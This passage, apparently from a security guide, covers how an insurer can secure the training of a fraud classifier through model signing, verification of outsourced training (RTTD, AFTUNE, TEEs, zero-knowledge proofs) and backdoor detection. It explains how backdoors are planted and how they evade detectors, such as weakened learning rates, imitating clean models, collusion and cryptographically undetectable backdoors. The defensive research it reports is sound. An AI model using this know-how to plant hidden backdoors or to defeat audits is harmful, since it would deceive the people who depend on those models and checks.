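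A signature proves who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the producer was honest. If the handler mislabels 25 claims and the second handler misses them, D is the hash of the mislabelled dataset, and every later check passes. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, make the same point about data from a trusted supplier in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020): cryptography can protect the data in transit, but an attacker may have poisoned them earlier. They recommend checking the reliability of the people who label data and checking random samples of labels from outside. After a fraud, investigators can still use the records to find which model versions used the handler's claims.

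### Model signing and SLSA

The insurer could use an existing file format for signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed software for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues described the standard signature format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025).

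A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into units. In the OpenSSF format, one signature covers a list of these files and their hashes, so changing any listed file invalidates the signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model's own files. An organisation can sign with Sigstore, its existing certificates or a plain key pair.

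Maruseac and colleagues call the format ready for adoption, but Sigstore's October 2025 release of the software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, is still labelled "alpha". The format covers only part of the insurer's chain. It can list a dataset beside a model, but this doesn't show that anyone trained the model on that dataset. OpenSSF plans to add fields for training data and hardware.

SLSA (Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the production step. Its build levels set increasing requirements for records of how a file came about:

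- Level 1: a record exists, but the producer could forge it.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
- Level 3: the service also keeps jobs from influencing each other and from reaching the signing key.

The insurer's training record should meet SLSA level 3, because the training job runs the contractor's code, which could otherwise sign a false record of its own work. SLSA comes from ordinary software development, and *Atlas* reports some early use in fine-tuning.

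Customers of managed fine-tuning services never receive the model file, so they can't check its signature. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing each of the model's answers to show which model version and training data produced it. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and Sharif says no production service does this yet.

### How Atlas works

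Atlas combines most of these ideas in one system. Three researchers at Intel Labs designed it for projects in which different companies supply the data, run the training and distribute the model. It divides these companies into six roles.

| Role | Work | Does Atlas trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact producer | Supplies data, code or models | No |
| MLaaS provider | Runs the training and other jobs | No |
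| Hub | Stores and distributes files | No |
| Transparency service | Keeps the records and the expected hashes | Yes |
| Verifier | Compares the records with what it expects | Yes |
| Model user | Uses the model or trains it further | Yes |

At each stage, a program on the provider's machines hashes everything that goes in and comes out. During training it also records changes to the weights and settings. The job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the machine's operator can't access. The TEE signs each record, which includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, as in the insurer's chain.

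The transparency service stores the records in a Merkle tree. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Changing any old record would change that last hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of the hash would notice.

A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the files with the expected hashes. It then checks that the job ran the right software in a TEE. Finally, it traces the model back through as many stages as the verifier's own rules require. These checks would detect a provider that swapped the dataset or skipped a stage.

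The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning a version of BERT and a model that ranks search results. In measurements they call preliminary, training took less than 8 per cent more time or computing, and storing earlier results cut checking time by up to half. The ranking model ran on ordinary Intel processors, but large models usually train on graphics processors, for which the researchers say hardware evidence is still limited. They also leave training across several TEEs to future work. The 8 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable basis for budgeting a large language model's training.

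Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that extract secrets by measuring it. A more practical problem is that model vendors, as well as independent organisations, are expected to run the transparency services, even though Atlas treats producers as untrusted. A dishonest vendor could then register the hash of a poisoned dataset as the expected one, and the dataset would pass every comparison. The insurer should have its audit department or an outside company keep the expected hashes, and somebody still has to check the data before registering its hash.

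### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Official guidance recommends many of the same controls, but little of it is binding. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), from the American standards agency, classifies attacks and defences. For the supply chain, it recommends using safe file formats, scanning model files for vulnerabilities, and publishing hashes so that people can verify the data they download. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations track where data came from, control access, and sign each approved revision of a dataset.

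RAND's *Model Manipulation*, part of a guide to AI security, describes the threat more than the controls. It rates altering a model as moderately difficult, with severe consequences, and says that public model repositories and weak provenance controls have made such attacks easier. It lists insiders and poor isolation among the causes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the system's provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The Act doesn't prescribe particular techniques, such as signatures. A claims handler with permission to edit labels probably isn't an unauthorised third party, but the wording on poisoning isn't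 limited to outsiders, so a careful company would guard against insiders too.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A fraud classifier for car claims is probably not on it, but the insurer should get legal advice before relying on that.

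### The insurer's access after these controls

The table assumes that the insurer has applied all the controls above and the intake procedure for suppliers.

| Component | Who can still change it | Remaining safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Claims department, cloud platform | A second handler approves each dataset version |
| Labels | Claims department, cloud platform | A second handler reviews changed labels and a sample of new ones |
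| Training code | Contractor, data team, cloud platform | Somebody other than the author approves each change |
| Architecture | Data team | A second person approves it, and the release job compares the delivered model with the specification |
| Starting weights | Publisher and hub before download, cloud platform during training | The insurer fixes the hash on download and tests the model |
| Settings | Data team, cloud platform | A second person approves them |
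| Container image | Data team, cloud platform | A second person approves the contents, and an automated job builds the image |
| Checkpoints | Cloud platform | Only the training job's identity can write to the folder |
| Model registry | Release job | A second person approves the release, and the server checks the hash |
| Serving configuration | Digital department | A second person approves each change |

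The data team could originally change eight of the ten components without approval, and now it can change none without it. The cloud platform could change seven and still can, because the safeguards on its rows apply to the insurer's own copies and staff and don't cover what the platform does during the job.

Each party still has some way to cause harm:

- A claims handler can label a fraudulent claim "genuine" the first time it arrives. Reviewing only changed labels would miss this, which is why the second handler also samples new ones.
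- A member of the data team can propose a filter or setting that favours poisoned claims and hope that the reviewer doesn't understand its effect.
- The contractor can hide a backdoor in a code change, but it has to get past a reviewer and can no longer alter the container image directly.
- The publisher can put a backdoor in the base model before the insurer downloads it. The hash then guarantees that the insurer keeps using exactly that model.
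- The digital department can alter claims on their way to the model, or the decisions on their way back, if a second person approves the change.
- The administrator of the insurer's cloud account, who did not appear in the original table, can grant any identity any permission. The insurer should require two people to approve such changes and keep the log where the administrator can't edit it.
- The cloud platform runs the machines that enforce the insurer's permissions and compute the hashes in the training record. Unless the job runs in a TEE, a dishonest platform can train on different data and still record the approved hash.

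## Checking that training was carried out as agreed

To detect a cloud platform that falsifies its training record, the insurer needs evidence the platform can't fake. The insurer could have other providers repeat part of the training, recompute randomly chosen pieces of the run, have the whole job run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or ask for a mathematical proof that each step was done correctly.

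### Repeating part of the run with other providers

A customer cannot check the training by having a second company train the same model and comparing the two files, because the weights will differ even if both companies train it honestly. Each provider processes the examples in its own random order, and processors round numbers slightly differently, so small differences build up over thousands of steps.

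*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* avoids this problem with a method called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), which compares short stretches of training.

1. The customer divides the run into stretches of, say, 2,000 steps and hires one main provider to do all of them. The main provider returns a checkpoint after each stretch.
2. The customer picks some stretches at random. For each one, it sends the starting checkpoint to several other providers, with the same data, code and settings, and they train for the same 2,000 steps.
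3. The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models.
4. The customer looks for a tight cluster of distances. Honest providers have done the same work, so their models should all be about equally far apart. A malicious provider has also taught its model a backdoor, which puts that model at irregular distances from the rest.
5. The customer tests whether the main provider's distances belong to the cluster.

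Suppose there are 16 providers and the customer assumes that 8 are honest. The 16 models form 120 pairs, and 28 of these pairs join two honest providers. The customer sorts the 120 distances and takes the 28 neighbouring values that vary least. If the main provider is honest, 7 of its 15 distances should resemble those 28. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. The customer rejects the main provider if the p-value is below 0.01. (The algorithm printed in the paper seems to reverse this rule and accept a provider whose p-value is below 0.01. The paper's text and results follow the rule given here.)

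The researchers recommend a distance called Zest, which compares how models behave. Zest hides different parts of some reference inputs and records the model's outputs. From these it estimates how much each part influences the model, then combines the estimates into a signature. The distance between two models is the distance between their signatures. Comparing the weights directly would take less computation, but a provider could defeat that check by planting the backdoor at a low learning rate, so that the weights hardly change.

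### How well it worked

The main experiments used eight honest and eight malicious providers, which trained models to classify CIFAR-10 photographs or GTSRB traffic signs. The malicious providers used eight variants of five known attacks, including BadNets with three different triggers. In 15 runs with different settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6 per cent. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of malicious providers identified, but RTTD identified all the malicious providers, and its one mistake was to fail an honest one.

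The same eight attacks recur throughout, so this is weaker evidence than 120 separate successes would be. None of them resembles ShadowPrint, which alters so few photographs that it might change a model's behaviour less during one stretch of training. The researchers did make some attacks harder to catch by weakening them until the trigger worked only slightly more often than chance. They also tested an attacker who knew about Zest, trained a clean model and adjusted the backdoored model to imitate it. Even with knowledge of the reference inputs, this attacker couldn't get the backdoored model close enough to the honest cluster to avoid detection.

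RTTD also worked on an existing classifier for ImageNet photographs, though that test left out one attack that ran out of memory. In the test closest to the insurer's project, five providers fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles by topic. Three were honest, one used special words as a trigger, and one used an attack called Hidden Killer. RTTD classified all five correctly, but five providers are too few to establish an error rate.

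The method works less well under some conditions:

- When training started from random weights, accuracy in the first stretch fell to 74 per cent, because honest models diverge quickly at that point. The researchers expect later training to erase a backdoor planted so early. The insurer starts from a trained language model, so it would probably avoid this problem.
- When the customer raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models spread out so much that RTTD could no longer find the cluster reliably.
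- Zest works only for classifiers. The researchers know of no suitable distance for models that generate text.

### What replication costs

Let T be the number of steps in the whole run, k the number in each stretch, m the number of stretches that the customer repeats, and n the number of providers, including the main one. In the worst case, the main provider needs to tamper with only a single step. Then

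chance of repeating the tampered stretch = m × k / T

extra training steps = m × k × (n − 1)

A training run of 45 stretches with 2,000 steps each has 90,000 steps. If the customer uses three providers and repeats 9 stretches, the chance of covering the tampered step is 9/45, or 20 per cent. The two other providers perform 36,000 extra steps, which is 40 per cent of the run. Repeating all 45 stretches is certain to cover the tampered step, but the extra steps rise to 200 per cent of the run, so the customer pays for the training three times.

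Tampering is more likely to be detected if the backdoor needs reinforcement. If a provider tampers with 5 of the 45 stretches, there is about a 69 per cent chance that at least one of them is among the 9 repeated. The main provider doesn't know how many stretches there will be, so it can't easily save its attack for the end, where no later training would weaken the backdoor. The customer should still repeat the last stretch every time.

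With three providers, however, the 40 per cent figure is too low. If two of the three are honest, there is only one distance between honest models, and one value can't form a cluster. The statistical test needs about six honest providers to work reliably. For five providers, the researchers replaced it with a simpler test for outliers. This test made no mistakes, but they admit that they chose its threshold to suit their results. For three providers, they suggest sending each job to every provider five times, which produces 15 models.

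| Arrangement | Stretches repeated | Chance of covering one tampered step, per cent | Extra training, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 providers, one copy each (too few for the test) | 9 of 45 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 providers, one copy each (too few for the test) | 45 of 45 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 providers, five copies each | 9 of 45 | 20 | 280 |
| 3 providers, five copies each | 45 of 45 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 8 providers, at least 6 honest | 9 of 45 | 20 | 140 |
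| 8 providers, at least 6 honest | 45 of 45 | 100 | 700 |

Replication has other drawbacks. The customer must download a checkpoint after every stretch of training, which managed fine-tuning usually doesn't allow. The insurer would also have to send claims containing medical details to every provider, and its privacy rules might forbid that.

RTTD takes fewer resources when customers use it to test providers before hiring them, with an artificial dataset that contains nothing private. A provider that passes could still cheat later, or an intruder could break in after the test.

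### When providers work together

RTTD assumes that malicious providers don't collude, so each one plants a different backdoor. The three-provider experiment relaxes this assumption, because all five models from the malicious provider contained the same backdoor. The researchers treated these five models as identical, which gave only 10 pairs with similar distances. The customer was looking for 45, the number of pairs among the ten honest models, so the test found the honest cluster and caught the malicious provider.

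If two of the three providers had colluded, their ten models would have formed 45 pairs with almost no distance between the two models in each. The test would probably have classed these models as the honest cluster and rejected the one honest provider. The researchers warn that the test will often be wrong whenever there are at least as many colluding models as honest ones.

Large cloud companies are unlikely to conspire against one insurer, but models trained by different providers could contain the same backdoor for other reasons. Two small providers might resell the services of the same third company. An intruder who stole the insurer's credentials could tamper with its jobs at every provider. The insurer should therefore ask each provider whose machines it uses, and keep a separate account and password for each provider.

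*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a form of replication that needs only one honest provider. It removes the randomness caused by hardware, so honest providers should return identical results, and a referee settles any difference. Two providers could then be enough, but both would have to run the job in a way that gives exactly reproducible results.

### Recomputing random blocks with AFTUNE

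*Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes AFTUNE, a system that needs only one provider and works even if the customer never receives the weights. The provider trains the model on its usual hardware and keeps a detailed record. Afterwards, a TEE recomputes parts of the run and compares the results with the record.

AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps, such as layers 5 to 8 during steps 801 to 808. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block, called boundary states. These include the results that one layer passes to the next, the gradients that travel back, and the weights at the start and end of the block. To commit to these states, the provider hashes each one and sends the hashes to the customer.

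After training, once the customer has all the hashes, it chooses blocks at random. The provider therefore has to commit to the hashes before it learns which blocks will be checked. For each chosen block, a TEE on the provider's premises loads the saved states, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation. The TEE outputs only whether the block passed, so the weights stay secret.

The provider computes the hashes itself, so a single block proves little. But each block's output is the next block's input, so any false numbers would have to be consistent with both blocks. The chain leads back to two things the provider can't change: the customer's own data and a base-model hash that the provider must publish before signing any contract.

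The researchers fine-tuned four models, two for text and two for images, and varied the size of the blocks. All figures except those in the last column are for 2,048 training examples.

| Model | Normal training time, seconds | Extra time for recording, per cent | Storage, gigabytes | Time to check one block, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (text) | 114.9 | 11–28 | 179–304 | 30–122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (text) | 62.8 | 18–36 | 131–201 | 21–76 |
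| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 24.1 | 25–83 | 10–35 | 9–74 |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.8 | 26–71 | 2–7 | 9–22 |

Larger blocks need less recording and storage but take longer to check. These figures are for a simple training method called SGD. With AdamW, a common alternative that keeps more data between steps, the extra time for Llama at the middle block size rose from 21 to 33 per cent.

### How many blocks to check

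If a provider has tampered with a share q of the blocks and the customer draws n of them at random, then

chance of drawing at least one tampered block ≈ 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of blocks have been tampered with, 100 random draws have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. A 95 per cent chance requires about 300 draws. These figures hold only if a check always recognises a tampered block.

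An attack is harder to find when it needs fewer blocks. Suppose the insurer has a provider fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on its 50,000 claims. One pass in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, the run has more than 3,000 blocks. If the provider edits the weights in one block, a random sample of 100 has about a 3 per cent chance of including it.

Even a 3 per cent chance of being caught may deter a provider with much to lose. For the small firm with 2 million euros of business, it raises the expected loss from 2,000 to 60,000 euros. A customer would need to check far more blocks to deter a provider with little to lose.

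Poisoned examples are easier to find than edited weights because training data enters at the first layers, so the customer can limit its checks to those blocks. The researchers calculate that an earlier attack with 1,401 poisoned examples would have affected at least 22 of these blocks, and that checking a random tenth of them would have exposed the attack 90 per cent of the time. AFTUNE can detect even a single altered example because the example's hash no longer matches, whereas RTTD relies on a change in the model's behaviour.

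The insurer also has reason to check the last layers. If a provider changed only a claim's label from "fraudulent" to "genuine", the text would still match. The change would appear in those layers, where training compares the model's answer with the label.

One pass over the claims has 391 blocks at the input end and 391 at the output end. Checking all 782 at 48 seconds each would take about ten and a half hours in one TEE, or less with several working in parallel. Ordinary training would take only 26 minutes at the speed reported in the paper. The records would fill about 3.6 terabytes, though shorter texts should need less.

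AFTUNE also has to tolerate rounding differences, because the TEE's processor doesn't reproduce the original results exactly. An attacker might try to hide a change within that tolerance. In the researchers' tests, the smallest change to the weights that planted a backdoor was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But they made the whole change at once. An attacker who added it gradually, as in Ersoy and colleagues' attack on split training, would need a smaller change in each block.

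In managed fine-tuning, training a model as agreed is of little use if the provider then answers queries with a different one. AFTUNE can record and check individual answers in the same way. For the two language models, this made each answer 4 to 15 per cent slower, and a check took 6 to 27 seconds. The model has to run at a higher numerical precision than many services use, because otherwise rounding errors are large enough to hide a false answer.

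A customer can't install AFTUNE alone, because the provider has to build it into its training software. An honest provider might want to do this, since AFTUNE would let it prove that it did the work. The checks would also expose ordinary fraud. If the provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would reveal this 87 per cent of the time.

### Running the whole job in a TEE

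If the entire job runs inside a TEE, the customer doesn't have to sample. When the machine starts, the hardware signs a measurement of the loaded software. In this process, called remote attestation, the customer compares the measurement with that of the container it approved, and can withhold the key to its encrypted claims unless the two match. Inside the TEE, the training program can check the hash of the data it loads, and the platform can't falsify the result.

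AFTUNE describes this as impractical for large models. Its TEE ran on an ordinary processor and had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for either of the language models. Even ViT-Large, the smallest of the four models tested, took 31 times as long to train inside it.

Newer graphics processors can be part of a TEE, which avoids most of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models of more than 40 billion weights on a machine with eight such processors, with and without the protection. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower with it. All of the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between the processors, so a job small enough for one processor would probably slow down less.

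Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured speed but not security. They also left out attestation time and training across several machines. Even so, the slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent is no more than AFTUNE's recording causes, and the processors' protection covers every step. For a job that fits on one machine, AFTUNE's main remaining advantage is that the provider can train on processors without this protection.

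Google Cloud already rents out such machines with earlier-generation H100 graphics processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

The customer has to trust the companies that make the processors. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) reviews many side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a TEE by observing its behaviour, such as how a program uses memory. Most of them threaten the privacy of the data rather than the correctness of the training. For checking training, the worst attack would be one that stole the key that signs the measurements, because the thief could then forge the evidence. AFTUNE has the same weakness, since its checks also run in a TEE.

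### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in a processor's maker. It lets the provider prove, without revealing the weights or the data, that it carried out a particular calculation. The provider first commits to both with short fingerprints. It then writes the training step as a large set of equations and answers random challenges about them. If any equation were false, the provider would almost certainly fail the challenges.

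Proving that training was carried out as agreed is slow. According to Xia and colleagues, a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. It covers only low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A newer system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four graphics processors, but its published results don't include the size of the model.

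If each batch of 16 claims fitted into one such step, proving one pass over the insurer's data would take four to nine days with VeriLoRA, or 15 to 27 hours with VFT. Memory is another limit. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model with 13 billion weights and long inputs, one step needed 45 gigabytes, more than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor can hold. Checking VeriLoRA's proofs took 14 to 31 per cent as long as producing them, so the customer would need substantial computing power too.

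Some proofs need less computation but cover only the result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a model reaches a claimed score on public test inputs. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training, and Xia and colleagues report 131 seconds for one test of a model with 13 billion weights. Such a proof would catch a provider that invented its scores, but not one that planted a backdoor. A customer who is offered a "proof of training" should ask whether it covers the training steps or only the final score.

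### A faithful run can still produce a backdoor

All these methods check that the provider followed its instructions. Like the signatures on the insurer's files, they can't detect a backdoor that was already in the agreed data, code or base model. If a claims handler has mislabelled 25 claims, honest providers will all return similar models, and AFTUNE, a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the provider used exactly those claims.

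The RTTD experiments show this for the starting weights. In some runs, the researchers gave the providers a checkpoint that already contained a backdoor. RTTD correctly recognised the providers that trained honestly from that checkpoint, but the customer would still have received a backdoored model from them. AFTUNE requires the provider to publish the base model's hash before signing a contract, which stops the provider from preparing a special version for one customer but not from putting a backdoor in the base model it uses for all of them.

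These methods therefore constrain a training provider, but not a dishonest internal partner or supplier. The insurer should finish reviewing its labels and code before it pays anyone to verify the run.

### Choosing a method

The insurer's best choice is probably to rent a machine with a confidential graphics processor and run the whole job in a TEE. The classifier should fit on one machine, and the insurer would need only one provider. It could also avoid the problem by training on its own machine. Fine-tuning a small language model on 50,000 claims is a modest job, and a company that can afford to have three providers repeat it could probably buy the hardware. The insurer would then depend on its own staff, who already have access to the data and code.

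| Providers available | Access to the weights | Extra cost | Method | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | Yes | A suitable machine | Train in-house | Its own staff |
| One, with confidential graphics processors | Not needed | 10–13 per cent, measured on one machine with eight processors | Run the whole job in a TEE | The processors' makers |
| One, willing to record the run | Not needed | 11–36 per cent for the language models tested, plus storage and checking | AFTUNE | The TEE, and chance if it checks only some blocks |
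| One, with far more time and computing power | Not needed | About 1,000 times the normal training time with VeriLoRA | Zero-knowledge proof of each step | The cryptography |
| Two | Needed, so that both can start from the same model | At least 100 per cent to repeat the whole run | Exact replication with a referee | One of the two providers, and the referee |
| Three | Needed | 280 per cent to repeat a fifth of the run | RTTD with five copies from each provider | Two of the three providers |
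| Eight or more | Needed | 140 per cent to repeat a fifth of the run with eight | RTTD with one copy from each provider | At least six providers |

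## Testing the delivered model for a backdoor

Since even a faithful training run can produce a backdoored model, the insurer also has to test the finished classifier. Measuring accuracy on held-back claims is necessary, but this will almost never expose a backdoor because the test claims are unlikely to contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one input per million, the probability that at least one of N test inputs contains it is

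1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

The chance that the trigger turns up is about 1 per cent for 10,000 test inputs and 0.2 per cent for the insurer's 2,000 test claims. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3 million claims. Even if the trigger did turn up, it would produce one more mistake among many ordinary ones. The trigger can also be something that nobody would think to test. In the bank example from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, it could be the last few digits of the loan amount the applicant requests.

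### Neural Cleanse

Many detection methods search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the standard early example. It needs the model and a small set of correctly labelled images, and it works as follows:

1. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images of other things.
2. It measures the size of each change by adding up how much the pixels differ.
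3. It compares the sizes and flags any label whose change is unusually small.

In a clean model, it takes a large change to make pictures of ships, dogs and lorries all look like cats. In a backdoored model, the trigger is a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a small change is enough. To decide what counts as unusually small, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index for each label:

index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.48 × median distance from the median size)

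The factor of 1.48 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 is suspicious. Suppose a model has ten labels and the changes have sizes 12, 41, 44, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56, 58 and 62. The median is 50 and the median distance from it is 6, so the first label has an index of 4.3 and the model fails the test.

A training provider can avoid this result by weakening the backdoor's learning signal. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* reports a test on CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers, the kind that Neural Cleanse was meant to catch. The provider used the normal learning rate for ordinary images and a hundredth of it for triggered ones. Neural Cleanse missed half of the ten backdoored models. With so few models, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths.

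At the lower rate, the model learns a weaker link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The shortcut still exists, but it no longer stands out. If the first label in the example had needed a change of 34 instead of 12, its index would have been 1.8 and the model would have passed. The weaker link also makes the trigger less reliable, but an attacker who can submit more than one false claim may accept that.

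Neural Cleanse would not help the insurer even against a careless attacker. With only two labels, both trigger sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always about 0.67 and the method can never flag either label. The search also relies on adjusting pixels by small amounts, which is impossible with words.

### Detection methods published since 2025

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams competed to identify backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models and when the tester has reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes far more computing but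 was arguably the most successful.

Reese and colleagues give the results as an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random would score 0.5. The best trigger-inversion scores were 0.86 to 0.93 for image classifiers, 0.92 to 0.95 for language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, and 1.00 for large language models. The score was only 0.71 for models that examine network traffic. A customer can't work out from an AUC how many clean models a detector would reject, because that depends on the threshold the customer chooses.

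BAIT, one of the two methods with a perfect score on large language models, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to finish it once it has the first word. BAIT tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as that first word, adds it to a range of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if the same continuation keeps appearing. Across 125 models, about half of them backdoored, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. BAIT still worked on the many backdoors that needed two triggers in different parts of the prompt, because it doesn't have to find the triggers.

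Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. The backdoors in the competition had fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies, and the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A real attacker could use a topic as the trigger, or settle for a lower success rate. BAIT also misses backdoors and raises false alarms on models that write code, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), because code is full of predictable sequences. On the insurer's classifier, BAIT has no sentence to complete, because the classifier's whole answer is one label.

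Microsoft has developed a scanner that has the model generate text without a prompt, then looks for fragments of poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector should assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. However, it mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt had anything to do with Harry Potter.

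For models that answer questions about images, *EntropyScan* (2026) measures how the model spreads its attention over a picture, using about 200 samples and little computing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a small language model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. The table also includes BAIT and Microsoft's scanner.

| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Access needed | Attacks in the tests |
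|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntropyScan | 97.3 per cent of 96 | 0 of 96 | Attention inside the model | Published attacks, including ShadowCast and ImgTrojan |
| BAIT | AUC of 0.98 | – | Probabilities of the model's outputs | Fixed replies, with one or two triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | The model, generating text without a prompt | Mainly fixed triggers |
| Comparison of fine-tuned weights | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6, after a correction | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and clean models for comparison | Attackers who froze some weights, camouflaged the backdoor or changed the learning rate |

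Some of the tests used too few clean models to establish a low false-positive rate. With 95 per cent confidence, a result of 0 of 96 means a true rate below about 3 per cent, but 0 of 13 is consistent with a rate of up to 21 per cent, and 0 of 6 with a rate of up to 39 per cent. The false-positive rate can also depend on how the clean models were trained. The first version of the weight comparison wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes solved this. In the EntropyScan tests, each clean model had the same settings as a backdoored one. This makes the comparison fair, but the tests do not show how the method treats a clean model from a supplier that uses different settings.

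Only some of these methods, including the weight comparison and *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), have been tested against an attacker who controls the training and tries to avoid detection. *CLIP-Inspector* searches for triggers in CLIP models that a provider has adapted by prompt learning. In its test, the attacker knew how the search worked and trained the model to ignore near copies of the trigger, so that near matches wouldn't guide the search towards it. The method still detected the backdoors reliably, and the attack's success rate fell by 30 to 40 per cent on average. Trying to evade a detector can therefore weaken an attack considerably, even when the detector is imperfect.

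### What cryptographers have proved

Each of these methods works against the backdoors it was tested on. Cryptographers have studied whether a provider could build a backdoor that defeats every feasible test, and the answer depends on what the tester can see.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proves that a provider can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can only send queries. The proof uses digital signatures like those on the insurer's files. The provider adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Watching the backdoor in use doesn't help, because each new message needs a new signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions,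 which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

This guarantee covers only the model's answers. A tester who can inspect its weights might notice the signature check, which the researchers do not try to disguise.

The same paper has a narrower result for testers who see all the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features, which are weights that the trainer draws at random and never changes. One kind passes its features through a cosine, and the other uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The provider follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. For the cosine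 network, the problem is finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. For the ReLU network, it is sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature version because adding the same secret change to any input activates them. In the lattice version, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the secret can find changes that work better than the provider's own. The result still matters to a customer who pays to have a training run verified, because a provider that chooses the random numbers could plant a backdoor while following every other instruction. The customer should therefore supply the random numbers.

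*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* extends the weights-visible result to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. Suppose that the first layer turns n input values into a smaller number, m. The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
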